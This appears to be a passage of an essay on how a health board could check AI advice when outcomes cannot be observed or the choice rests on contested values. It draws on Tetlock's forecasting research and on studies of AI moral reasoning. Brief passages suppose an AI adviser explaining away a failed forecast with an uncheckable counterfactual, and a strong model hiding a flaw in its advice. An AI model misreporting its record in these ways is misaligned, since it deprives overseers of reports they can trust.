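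Another approach needs no outcome because it scores forecasts against other people's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market in which people bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real results to decide the bets, so their success doesn't show that a market works when everyone knows that no result is coming. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets produce truthful forecasts only if the traders have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In politics, people with the same information often hold different beliefs.

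### How people fill in the missing outcome

Tetlock's studies of political experts show that people's judgments can follow their ideology when they can't observe the alternative. In the early 1990s, he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Conservatives tended to say it probably would, while liberals tended to say it probably wouldn't and that Reagan had, if anything, slowed its transformation. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to help measure it. Both sides agreed that Reagan could easily have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened next.

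Experts can use the same freedom to defend failed forecasts. According to *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would be. Liberals had worried that Reagan was driving the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought the system wasn't going to change. Yet afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives replaced their failed forecast with the claim that the United States had forced the Soviet Union to transform. Nobody could check this, because it depended on what would have happened without American pressure. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which the researcher always gets to invent the control group's data.

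An AI adviser could do the same. Suppose it forecast that the region would lose 960 life-years after the closure, and the region loses 1,020. The AI says that the winter was bad and that the region would have lost 1,060 without the closure, so the closure still saved 40. This might be true, since a bad winter would have raised both figures. The board can confirm that the winter was bad, but not that it added exactly 60 life-years to the loss. Before the vote, the board can at least make the AI write down its forecasts with and without the closure, along with how much it would change them after a bad winter.

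In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock (2014) favours tournaments partly for this reason. Participants have to make clear forecasts in advance, so those who keep losing come under pressure to reconsider, whereas in ordinary politics they can easily explain their mistakes away. But a tournament can only score forecasts about what actually happens. It would have shown that both camps were wrong about Gorbachev, but it would not have helped settle the argument about Reagan.

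If a board can't judge the adviser by outcomes, it might judge the adviser's reasoning instead. Tetlock's team tested something close to this on human forecasters. In the fourth year of a tournament run for the US intelligence community, it held some people accountable for the quality of their reasoning, some for their accuracy, and some for both. Those judged on reasoning gave better explanations but less accurate forecasts than those judged on accuracy, and those judged on both fell in between. Reading the explanations did make other forecasters more accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to treat good reasoning as a substitute for a record of accuracy, though Tetlock said he didn't fully understand why the people who gave better explanations made less accurate forecasts.

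### How far a more capable AI would help

Where there are many similar cases, a more capable AI could make checking much easier. Much of the variation in stroke losses comes from causes such as cold winters and an ageing population. If an AI system could predict enough of this variation to cut the unexplained standard deviation from 60 to 30, the trial would need only 9 regions in each group instead of 36. Statisticians already build tools that estimate missing outcomes. *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (2025) presents a method that uses records of many units over time to forecast unobserved outcomes. In several simulations, this method was more accurate than two existing ones.

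In principle, a good enough model could make the result from even one region informative. If the model could predict, to within 5 life-years, how many a region would lose with its maternity unit open, then a loss of 960 after closure, against a prediction of 1,000, would be strong evidence that closing the unit had reduced the loss. But the board would first need to know that the model was that accurate, and it could find out only by testing the model on comparable regions that had kept their units. Nobody could run that test for the country with the new constitution, because no set of sufficiently similar countries exists.

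People could also look at the adviser's other forecasts. At the same talk, somebody asked Tetlock how to assess forecasts of what would have happened if the United States had not invaded Iraq. He imagined forecasters who, before the invasion, predicted what would follow in either case, some of whom correctly foresaw the sectarian conflict. Tetlock thought it was "not meaningless" in substance to infer that those forecasters were also more likely to be right about Iraq without an invasion, while Axelrod thought the inference depended on how alike the questions were. Understanding Iraqi politics might help someone get both forecasts right, but a person might correctly predict Washington's decision to invade without knowing anything about Iraq.

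Two AI systems can also be equally accurate about the chosen option and still disagree about whether it helps. Suppose both forecast that the region will lose 960 life-years if it closes the unit, but one forecasts a loss of 1,000 if the unit stays open and the other forecasts 950. Closing the unit would then save 40 life-years by the first system's estimates and lose 10 by the second's. If the region closes the unit and loses 960 life-years, both forecasts about closure will have been correct. If every authority follows the first system and closes its unit, the two systems can have identical records for years.

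Researchers who want to score AI systems on what would have happened otherwise therefore tend to build artificial worlds. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies systems that predict how a road scene would have unfolded if the car had driven differently. Real driving data show only one outcome for each episode, so the researchers use a simulator to run the same scene again with a different action by the car. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test AI forecasters on a strategy game for similar reasons. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), which covers forecasts under hypothetical conditions, has correct answers for the data its researchers generated, but records the correct answer for real data as an empty set. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, faced the same obstacle with human forecasters. It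 tested methods for counterfactual forecasting by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

A system that does well in these tests has shown it can predict the effects of a change in a simulated world with programmed rules. That is some reason to take its other forecasts more seriously, especially if it also does well in real trials. It is weaker evidence that its forecasts about a constitution are right, because nobody knows whether the simulation leaves out whatever would have caused a coup.

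A capable AI adviser can also look for things people could check now. The two systems might disagree about the maternity unit because one assumes the stroke team will treat patients half an hour sooner and the other assumes no change. The board can measure treatment times within months, and if they haven't improved, it has good reason to doubt the 1,000. A better adviser would probably find more of these tests than a human analyst, and each test would reduce the guesswork in the missing figure. Some guesswork would remain, because neither the analyst nor the AI can observe what would have happened if the unit had stayed open.

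## Advice that turns on contested values

Even if the health board knew exactly what would happen with its maternity unit open and with it closed, it would still have to decide whether the life-years gained were worth the long journeys.

### Why more facts don't complete the check

The argument that people can't fully check such advice has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The advice to close the unit is right only relative to some weight for a family's long journey.
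2. No observation shows which weight is correct.
3. Therefore the board can't complete the check by learning more facts.

The example shows how much of the question better facts can settle. Closing the unit is right for anyone who gives each journey a weight below the break-even point, which is the yearly gain in life-years divided by the 400 journeys.

Suppose the AI first estimates the gain at 10 to 70 life-years. The tipping point could then be from 0.025 to 0.175, or about nine days to nine weeks of life. A member whose weight is 0.05 can't be sure how to vote, because closing would be wrong by her own values if the gain were below 20 life-years. A better AI narrows the estimate to between 38 and 42, which puts the tipping point between 0.095 and 0.105. Her weight is below that whole range, so she should now vote to close.

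The better estimate does not settle her dispute with a colleague whose weight is 0.2. He would have voted to keep the unit at any estimate in the original range, and he still would. If anything, they now disagree more clearly, because she is no longer unsure.

Both of them would have voted to close the unit if the gain had been 90 life-years, and to keep it if the gain had been 15. Different weights lead to different votes only when the tipping point lies between those weights. People can therefore check value-laden advice without agreeing on values when one option comes out ahead on every weight that any of them would defend.

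### The same recommendation from three advisers

Suppose a colleague at a neighbouring authority, a weak AI model and a much stronger model each send the board the same recommendation, in identical words. All three advise closing the unit because the 40 life-years a year that a stroke team would gain outweigh 400 long journeys.

The board should treat the figure of 40 differently depending on its source. If the strong model has a good record of forecasting stroke losses, the board has more reason to believe its figure. The strong model has probably also considered more alternatives, so its omission of a midwife-led unit is better evidence against that option. But it could probably also hide a flaw better than the other sources could. The board can also ask the colleague how the closure went in her region.

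None of this helps the board check the claim that the gain outweighs the journeys. The board cannot look up the correct weight for any of the three, and a procedure that could expose a wrong weight in the strong model's copy would also expose it in the colleague's. The board might feel more inclined to accept the strong model's weight, but it would then need separate grounds for trusting the model's moral judgment. The capability gap affects how hard it is to check the 40, but not how hard it is to check the weight.

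### Advice based on the user's own values

Advice is easier to check when the user supplies the weights, because she only has to confirm that the AI applied them faithfully. A board member who tells the AI that a long journey is worth 0.05 life-years can check this with a calculator. Much everyday advice is like this, because people often want to know what to do given what they already care about.

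This is only as reliable as her knowledge of her own weights. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that the values people rely on change with small changes in the situation. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. Similarly, a member might give 0.05 while thinking of a summer drive, then find that far too low for a woman in labour on an icy road. The AI could help by pointing out what her figure implies, for example that she would also close the unit for a gain of only 21 life-years. If she finds that unacceptable, she has learned something about her values by reflection, without observing anything new about the unit.

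A board also has to combine the values of several people. The same essay describes a couple, Alice and Bob, deciding who gets the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says it would give her 1, but Alice may still enjoy it more, because their units may differ in size. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whose work the essay discusses, think that people settle such cases by a convention that could have turned out differently. Measuring everything in life-years gives the board a nominal common unit, but a stroke patient and a rural mother who both answer 0.05 may still mean different things by it.

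### Moral disputes that turn out to be factual

People who seem to disagree about values sometimes disagree about facts. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes moral disagreement from two simpler kinds. A disagreement about whether the cinema is open is factual, and the two people can go and look. Two people who want to go on holiday together, one to ski and the other to snorkel, have different preferences and need a compromise. In her example of a moral disagreement, Emma thinks she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. Both would love to go on holiday, but only if it is morally permissible, so they don't differ in what they want.

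The board may find that its dispute is partly factual. Suppose the member whose weight is 0.2 expects the longer drives to cause one baby's death a year, a loss of about 80 life-years. Divided among 400 families, that is 0.2 each, which equals his weight. If records from regions with similar roads show one such death every ten years, his figure falls to 0.02. He should then vote to close, unless he values sparing each family the fear and inconvenience at more than 0.08. The board could have investigated the risk of deaths from the start, but he had included it in his weight without saying so.

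It is therefore worth asking each member what facts would change their figure before concluding that they have different values. An AI adviser could help by searching for such facts. But some members might keep the same weights after learning everything relevant, and the original argument applies to their remaining disagreement.

### How much evidence is enough

The board also can't leave all the facts to experts and keep all the values for itself. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

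The trial of maternity closures in 72 regions included two such decisions. It allowed a 5% risk of detecting an effect that wasn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real gain of 40 life-years. A rural family might want to cut the first risk to 1%, because they could lose their maternity ward for no benefit. That would take 53 regions in each group instead of 36. Someone at high risk of a stroke might care more about the second risk. The researchers can't use the stroke data to decide which of these preferences to follow.

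Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values could not be completely excluded from how scientists justify their ideas. Philosophers had once hoped to confine values to the stage at which scientists come up with ideas, and to have scientists justify those ideas by reason and evidence alone.

An AI adviser could avoid part of the problem by reporting probabilities and letting the board decide what is probable enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion as it applies to people who advise governments, arguing that for practical reasons they can't avoid making value judgments. For instance, an AI that reports a gain of 10 to 70 life-years has decided which studies were good enough to include and how sure it should be that the true figure lies within that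 range.

A board could therefore approve a value judgment while thinking it is only checking facts. It can guard against this by asking the AI to repeat the analysis with stricter and looser standards of evidence. If the recommendation stays the same, the choice of standard did not affect it.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

If there are moral facts, and one of them is the correct weight to give a family's journey, the AI's advice could be wrong even if everyone on the board accepted the weight it used. The difficulty would look more like ignorance, and a good enough reasoner might find the right figure. But the board still couldn't work out that figure from the stroke statistics. Robinson points out that people in a moral disagreement, unlike those in a simple factual one, often can't agree on what would count as good evidence.

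If there are no moral facts, the board can check whether the advice follows from the weights it has chosen, and it has no further correct answer to miss. Calling the advice uncheckable would then be slightly misleading. More facts about strokes and journeys wouldn't settle the dispute in either case, so the argument doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. Their existence matters more for whether a better adviser could know something about the weights that the board doesn't.

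Both versions assume that each person has a weight. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses goals that people need to pursue together and can't reduce to one another, and notes that ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems that stem from this problem. A board member who rejects the whole idea of a sum because she thinks families have a right to a nearby ward could not use an AI's calculation of the tipping point, even one carried to ten decimal places.

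### How AI systems handle questions that divide people

A second AI system, or a debate between two, can help a board find facts that its adviser left out. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, in these roles on questions without an agreed answer. The questions came from ten datasets covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and other kinds of disagreement.

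Each model first answered the questions and could say that a question was debatable. It then compared short arguments for the two opposing answers, written by another copy of the same model, and either picked a winner or called a tie. Finally, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The researchers counted how often it stayed neutral.

The moral dilemmas were 43 stories on which at most 70% of the people asked had given the same answer. In one, the question is whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would leave him paraplegic but save four others from paraplegia. GPT-4o was neutral on 84% of the dilemmas when it answered them itself, on 39% when it compared two arguments and on 30% after a debate. On a set of 100 controversial public questions, the figures were 94%, 18% and 28%.

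Neutrality also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o's neutral answers to the moral dilemmas fell from 84% to 30% when the researchers stopped offering it a neutral option. Not every form of judging made models take sides more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was neutral on 40% of the dilemmas when answering them, but it gave both sides equal scores on 60% when it scored the arguments one at a time.

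A tie isn't always the right result, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes want a model to take a side on a divisive question. Some of their questions, such as whether parallel universes exist, are also hard because nobody knows the facts. Still, if a health board asked for a debate about its maternity unit, the debate could easily produce a clear winner even though no debate can settle the question.

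The winner wouldn't necessarily have much better arguments, either. The judges seemed to care more about reasoning and presentation than about which side an argument took, and they scored the two sides only about one point out of ten apart on average. Judging an adviser by the quality of its reasons, a common substitute check, therefore barely separated two answers that couldn't both be right. Changing the debaters also made little difference to how often a judge called a tie.

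*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at how AI models weigh competing considerations. It gave models 14 choices that people had faced in an earlier experiment, each between two patients who needed the same kidney and who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times. Across the 14 choices, 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the AI answers, depending on the model.

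This comparison needs some care, since one person asked the same questions 60 times would probably also give similar answers each time. The researchers reply that it is the relevant comparison when people repeatedly ask a single system such questions. A hospital that did this could end up with little idea of how much people disagree.

In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight types of patient, who were either young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Every model agreed with the people about which two types should have the highest priority and which two the lowest, but people and models differed over the four in between. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People and models broadly agreed that youth, light drinking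 and good health each counted in a patient's favour, but disagreed about how much, as the members of the health board do.

Some of the models' priorities weren't stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they answered all the questions in one conversation, but age ahead of drinking when they saw each question separately. A user could discover this by asking again in a new conversation. The inconsistency would be a good reason not to rely on either answer, but it wouldn't show which priority was right.

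The researchers also let the models flip a coin, an option that people used regularly but the models hardly ever did. Training on human decisions partly helped. After four models had learned from 3,960 choices by 132 people, the best predicted 77% of those people's other choices, up from 58%. When the training data included coin flips, the models started flipping coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the human hadn't flipped one.

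The study used simplified scenarios and models that are no longer current, and its participants came mostly from wealthy Western countries. Newer models might match human choices much better. But the study measures how closely models' choices match people's, and a model could match the majority on a question that the majority gets wrong. The board therefore couldn't use even a perfect score to check the weight.

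### Three ways to handle the disagreement

Robinson describes three ways an AI system can proceed when the people affected by a decision disagree morally. In a moral solution, the system applies a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignores the details of the disagreement. In a compromise solution, it combines people's views, for instance by voting. In an epistemic solution, it treats their views as evidence about what is morally right and then allows for the remaining uncertainty.

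These methods can give different answers even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose three of the five board members value sparing a family the journey at 0.05 life-years, and the other two at 0.2. The gain from closing is 40 life-years.

- **Moral:** a system built to maximise years of life gives the journeys no weight and recommends closing the unit. A system built to protect a right to local care recommends keeping it.
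- **Compromise:** the members vote, and closing wins by three votes to two.
- **Epistemic:** the system treats each member's figure as equally likely to be right. The average is 0.11, so 400 journeys count for 44 life-years, which is more than the gain. The system recommends keeping the unit.

The vote does not reflect how strongly the two minority members object, but the average does. Someone has to decide whether the strength of their objections should count, which is also a moral question.

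Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, because picking one of the disputed theories doesn't resolve the dispute, and principles that everyone accepts usually leave a lot undecided. She doesn't think either of the other two is better in general. People may accept the result of a vote, but they may also accept the result of a system that gives everyone's views equal weight as evidence. But if there are no moral facts, she says, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense.

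She thinks choosing among the methods is risky because the choice could be morally wrong and could do serious harm. Asking the board to choose doesn't remove the risk, since its members may also disagree about which method to use and how to settle that disagreement. Whoever designs the system eventually has to choose a starting point without certainty or full agreement.

She proposes choosing whichever approach carries the least moral risk in the case at hand. A compromise based on health preferences guessed from people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than an epistemic approach that draws on the views of moral philosophers, but better information about preferences might reverse the order. This is reasonable advice for avoiding obvious mistakes, but it is less helpful to the health board. The board would have to say how bad it is to close a unit wrongly compared with wrongly keeping it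 open, which requires deciding how much weight to give the journeys, and its members disagree about that.

Robinson is mainly concerned with AI systems that make decisions, though she notes that a system that only gives advice can also affect people in morally significant ways. But an adviser can avoid choosing a weight. It can tell the board to close the unit if sparing a family the journey is worth less than about five weeks of life, and otherwise to keep it open. The board can check this advice as it would any other factual claim, and its members can see where they disagree. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend that systems show several plausible recommendations instead of one.

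The board would still have to choose the weight, and who should have a say in that choice is a political question. Even the conditional advice contains some value judgments. By measuring the benefit in life-years, the AI counts saving a 50-year-old as a greater benefit than saving an 80-year-old. A board member who thinks both lives should count equally would need a different calculation.

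## Whether a good adviser on ethics could be recognised

If an adviser had better moral judgment than the health board's members, the board could also let it choose the weight for the families' journeys and vote accordingly. But the members would first need some reason to think its judgment was better.

### The credentials problem

People can test an expert whose work they don't understand by checking whether the expert's predictions come true, as in Goldman's eclipse example. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath makes the same point about weather apps, whose users can go outside and see whether it rains.

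McGrath contrasts this with a choice between two moral philosophers, Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard. Singer is a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, while Korsgaard follows Kant, and their theories give different answers. To find out which of them is more reliable, someone has to compare their answers with her own moral judgments, so the check is no better than those judgments. If her judgments are poor, she will probably choose an adviser who shares her mistakes. By contrast, a person with a terrible sense of direction can still notice which of his friends get lost.

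Philosophers call the difficulty of recognising a good adviser on ethics the credentials problem. People who need an adviser's answers can't tell whether they are right, because that would take enough moral expertise to do without the adviser.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, describes two conditions a moral expert must meet to be useful to anyone. She must know considerably more about right and wrong than most people, who already know that deception and breaking promises are usually wrong. Others must also be justified in trusting her. She could meet the first condition but not the second, so there could be moral experts whom nobody has good reason to trust.

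Philosophers developed this argument about human advisers, often hospital ethicists, and it does not depend on how capable the adviser is. If Singer and Korsgaard were AI systems, whether weak or far more intelligent than any human, the person choosing between them would still have only her own moral judgments to check their answers against.

McGrath thinks people have some access to evidence, and she calls the contrast with other fields a difference of degree. If moral philosophers had a breakthrough and all came to agree, outsiders might reasonably treat them as experts. Unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust. By the same reasoning, protests in the rural district would be some evidence that closing the maternity unit was unfair, although people also protest against fair decisions.

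She also suggests a moral version of a track record. Suppose a board member has disagreed with an adviser about ten past cases and, after further thought and experience, has come to agree with it on eight. If they disagree about an eleventh, the board member has some reason to think the adviser is right. This uses her later judgments to test her earlier ones, so it works only if reflection tends to improve her views. An adviser that was merely very persuasive could build the same record.

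McGrath's interviewers propose looking through history for people who were morally ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham was early to take the suffering of animals seriously, and John Stuart Mill was early to defend the rights of women. Both were utilitarians. McGrath agrees that this counts somewhat in favour of utilitarianism, though she would want to compare the record of Kant's followers. But she doubts that successful reformers share traits that people could look for in advance. Bentham reached his view by applying an abstract principle, whereas she thinks American opinion about same-sex couples changed in the 1990s largely because well-liked public figures came out as gay. This historical test also judges past thinkers by present opinion, so it would count against anyone who was right about something that most people still get wrong.

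Singer has suggested looking at qualifications instead. On his list, a moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the relevant facts and has time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet these standards about as fully as anyone can and still disagree with one another, so some of them must be wrong. An AI system might know more theories and facts than any professor and never run short of time, but two such systems could also disagree. The list would help the board reject an ignorant or careless adviser, but not choose between two good ones that recommended different weights.

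### Whether deferring would be wrong anyway

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring about ethics, even to a person who knows better. McGrath imagines a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but has become a vegetarian because his wife told him it was immoral. This seems odd, but it would not seem odd if he turned left because she told him to and had the better sense of direction.

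She calls this pure moral deference, because the wife has no extra facts about farming and the husband's judgment isn't impaired by tiredness or self-interest. When the board accepts an AI system's estimate that closing the unit gains 40 life-years, it is deferring about facts. If the board also accepted the weight the AI gives to the journeys, while knowing everything relevant about the roads and the families, that would be pure moral deference.

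*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness by pointing out that deferring to an equal is suspicious on any subject. If two people are equally good judges of a question, neither has much reason simply to adopt the other's answer. On this account, the oddness should fade when the adviser is clearly a better judge than the person asking. A sufficiently capable AI system might be a better judge, but the board would have to know that it was, which would require solving the credentials problem.

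Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, argues that there is no good objection to deferring to others on moral questions. In his example, a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host has a tiny flat and a baby. He could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel or ask a friend with more space. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, says it doesn't. He can't see why, but takes her word for it.

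Critics say that the host misses out on moral understanding by deferring to Gina. Sreenivasan agrees that understanding is valuable, but points out that the host can't get it here. He can only defer, guess or do nothing, and guessing would give him no more understanding than deferring, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to prefer guessing. Even if he could and should have worked out the answer himself, his mistake was to give up on thinking it through, and he would have made the same mistake by guessing.

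This is a convincing defence of taking Gina's advice, but it assumes the host already knows she is reliable. The difficult part for the health board is knowing whether its adviser is reliable.

### Carrying trust over from easier questions

Sreenivasan has an answer for some cases. He wants evidence that indicates reliability, that a non-expert can use and that isn't controversial. Easy cases provide such evidence. Anyone who knows what kindness is can see that helping an old lady across the street is kind. He thinks that if one person does such things more reliably than others, people have reason to trust her about kindness in harder cases too, because the same sorts of consideration matter in both.

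He limits the claim to kindness, and says that hard judgments about generosity or gratitude aren't related to the easy ones in the same way. He thinks it is less reasonable to infer that someone reliable about one virtue is reliable about another. He also leaves open whether people have any good way to identify an expert on what is right overall, when all the virtues and the conflicts between them count. An expert on kindness could tell the board how unkind the closure would be to rural families, but the board wants to know whether that unkindness outweighs the deaths from strokes.

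Easy cases may also be less informative about an AI system than about a person. Developers train their models on many such cases, so a model may handle familiar ones well but lack whatever helps a kind person handle unfamiliar ones. And if all the leading models give the obvious answers, easy cases can't help anyone choose between them.

A more ambitious version of the argument starts from an AI system's record outside ethics. If the system has an excellent record on forecasts, mathematics and law, perhaps people should trust it on moral questions as well. This argument has some merit, because many bad moral judgments come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or wishful thinking, and a system with such a record is less likely to make those mistakes.

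How much less likely depends on a number that nobody knows. Suppose that 30% of the available advisers are good judges of how to weigh lives against journeys, and that 90% of those good judges have excellent factual records. If 80% of the bad judges have excellent records too, the chance that an adviser with an excellent record is a good judge is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

so the record has told the board almost nothing. If only 20% of the bad judges have excellent records, the chance is about 66%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, somebody would have to examine a group of advisers after establishing which of them weighed lives and journeys correctly. Nobody can do that without already knowing the correct weight.

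Researchers can at least test whether models that do well on checkable questions also produce better moral reasoning. In *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues scored models' reasoning about moral dilemmas and compared the results with four other measures, covering users' preferences, general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, and programming. The correlations were weak, ranging from about −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship. Larger models didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same developer, though they usually did once the researchers corrected for the length of the reasoning.

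This result is a reason not to assume that skill carries over, but it isn't strong evidence. The comparison covered only about fourteen models, most of them very capable, and a relationship that is clear across a wide range of ability can disappear within a narrow one. The result also depends on whether the scores measure good moral reasoning.

### Marking the reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with reference answers from sources such as crowd workers or experts. The credentials problem then applies to whoever supplied those answers. Because so many moral questions are contested, Snoswell and his co-authors would rather test the quality of the models' reasoning.

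Chiu's group built a test of this kind. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, to write marking rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric lists at least 20 things that a good answer should include or avoid, weighted from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A second expert reviewed each rubric. The researchers then had an AI model use the rubrics to mark other models' reasoning.

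A much shorter rubric for the maternity unit might give 3 points for considering the families' journeys, 3 for considering the stroke patients and 2 for suggesting another option, and count 2 points against any answer that recommends something illegal. An adviser that discusses both groups, suggests no other option and stays within the law would handle 8 of the 10 points correctly and score 80%, whether it told the board to close the unit or keep it.

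The researchers designed the rubrics to be neutral in this way, and tested this. For 30 dilemmas, they had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for each of the two conclusions. The two sets of arguments averaged 53% and 55%, and did not differ significantly. Arguments that the experts deliberately wrote to be worse scored significantly differently from the good ones. A board could therefore use such a rubric to detect poor reasoning, but couldn't rely on a high score to decide how to vote.

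Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best models scored around 60% to 70%. The experts' own good arguments scored lower. The comparison is rough, since the experts covered only 30 dilemmas and longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Still, a score of 65% is not evidence that a model reasons worse than a philosopher.

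Chiu's group marked the working that models produced before answering. The models correctly handled between 72% and 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only between 27% and 65% of those about logical reasoning. The logical reasoning criteria included explaining how to trade off conflicting considerations, which is what the health board needs the most help with.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had written rubrics listing everything a good answer should consider, while the models had written ordinary answers without seeing the rubrics. An ordinary answer may leave out a consideration that its author knows about. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too. On 100 of the dilemmas, the rubrics written by three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers'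 rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, covered the most, at 89%. It had scored 71% when it wrote ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

However, four much smaller and older models covered 81% to 86%, and one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their ordinary answers had scored only 53% to 58%, well behind those of the leading models. The changed method raised all the models' scores and removed most of the difference between weak and strong ones. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models know most of the relevant moral considerations. That is plausible, but a test that nearly every model passes is little help in choosing an adviser.

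Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Some combined several points or required a point to be made in a particular way. One might require an answer both to consider the families' fear and to explain how that fear affects the argument. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed more general versions of those it judged too specific, and a Google model reviewed the changes. The process changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71% to 89%, and the small models again did nearly as well as the large ones.

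The original rubrics may well have been too strict, since their instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. But some of the deleted requirements may have distinguished a careful argument from a list. AI models also rewrote the criteria and marked the answers, so any blind spots they share could affect both steps. A test that relies this heavily on AI moral judgment gives the board weaker evidence about whether to trust that judgment than a test marked by people would.

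The models' rubrics also included many points that the philosophers' rubrics lacked, more than twice as many as the reverse across the 100 dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar examined. Most of the difference was in points about practical wisdom and humility, such as separating facts from assumptions or suggesting steps someone could take. On consequences, harms and benefits, each side made about 900 points that the other missed. An adviser that raises considerations the board had not thought of is useful whether or not anyone can certify it as an expert, because the members can assess each one themselves.

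None of this measures whether a model gives each consideration the right weight. Zhu and Lazar accept that someone still has to establish whether an answer's argument is reasonable, and that the rubric method can't fully do this.

### Following the user's moral outlook

A person with a settled moral outlook can check whether an adviser reasons within it, just as a board member can check whether an AI applied her own weights. Chiu's group had experts write rubrics for 150 scenarios, with each rubric based on one of five ethical theories, and then told the models which theory to use. Only 13 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether people could steer a model's moral outlook.

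Models averaged 66% with Kant's theory and 65% with utilitarianism. They averaged 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, and 57% with a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Scores varied much more between models than between theories. With virtue ethics, the best model scored 75% and the worst 28%.

A follower of Aristotle could therefore get much less faithful advice than a utilitarian from the same system. She might not notice if she knew little about her own tradition, but a specialist could tell her, which makes faithfulness one of the more practical things to check. But this check takes the user's outlook as given, so an adviser that faithfully followed a cruel person's values would pass.

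### Testing for coherence

The board could also ask an adviser many related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Lazar thinks this coherence is the most important thing to test next. Current models can easily justify either side of a single question. A model whose answers have to fit together across many questions can't as easily invent a new principle each time, and people have more reason to think that its stated reasons guide it.

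He tested this with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took statements that contained a quantity and made seven versions of each, ordered from least to most worth choosing. In an invented example, the versions might run from saving 10 life-years to saving 70. Each model then chose between each version and each of a set of other statements, such as sparing 400 families a long journey. The researchers repeated each choice 20 times, swapping the order of the two statements in half of the repetitions. A model that chooses to save 40 life-years in 12 of the 20 repetitions should choose to save 50 at least as often against the same alternative. If it does so only 9 times, its choices are inconsistent.

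According to Lazar, the best models' choices followed the expected order between 70% and 80% of the time. A model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant scored 10%. The models ranked the seven versions themselves with about 97% accuracy, so the failures weren't due to confusion about the ladders. Some lapses may be due to chance, since 20 repetitions give only a rough estimate of how often a model prefers something. But *Incoherent Values?* concludes that general imprecision can't explain the lapses, because they were more common on religion and personal freedom than on life and species.

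Lazar suspects that training gives models a fairly steady character on subjects close to the training material and a much less steady one elsewhere, though he hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, an AI adviser's judgments would be most stable on easy moral cases, so good answers to those would be weak evidence that it can be trusted on divisive ones.

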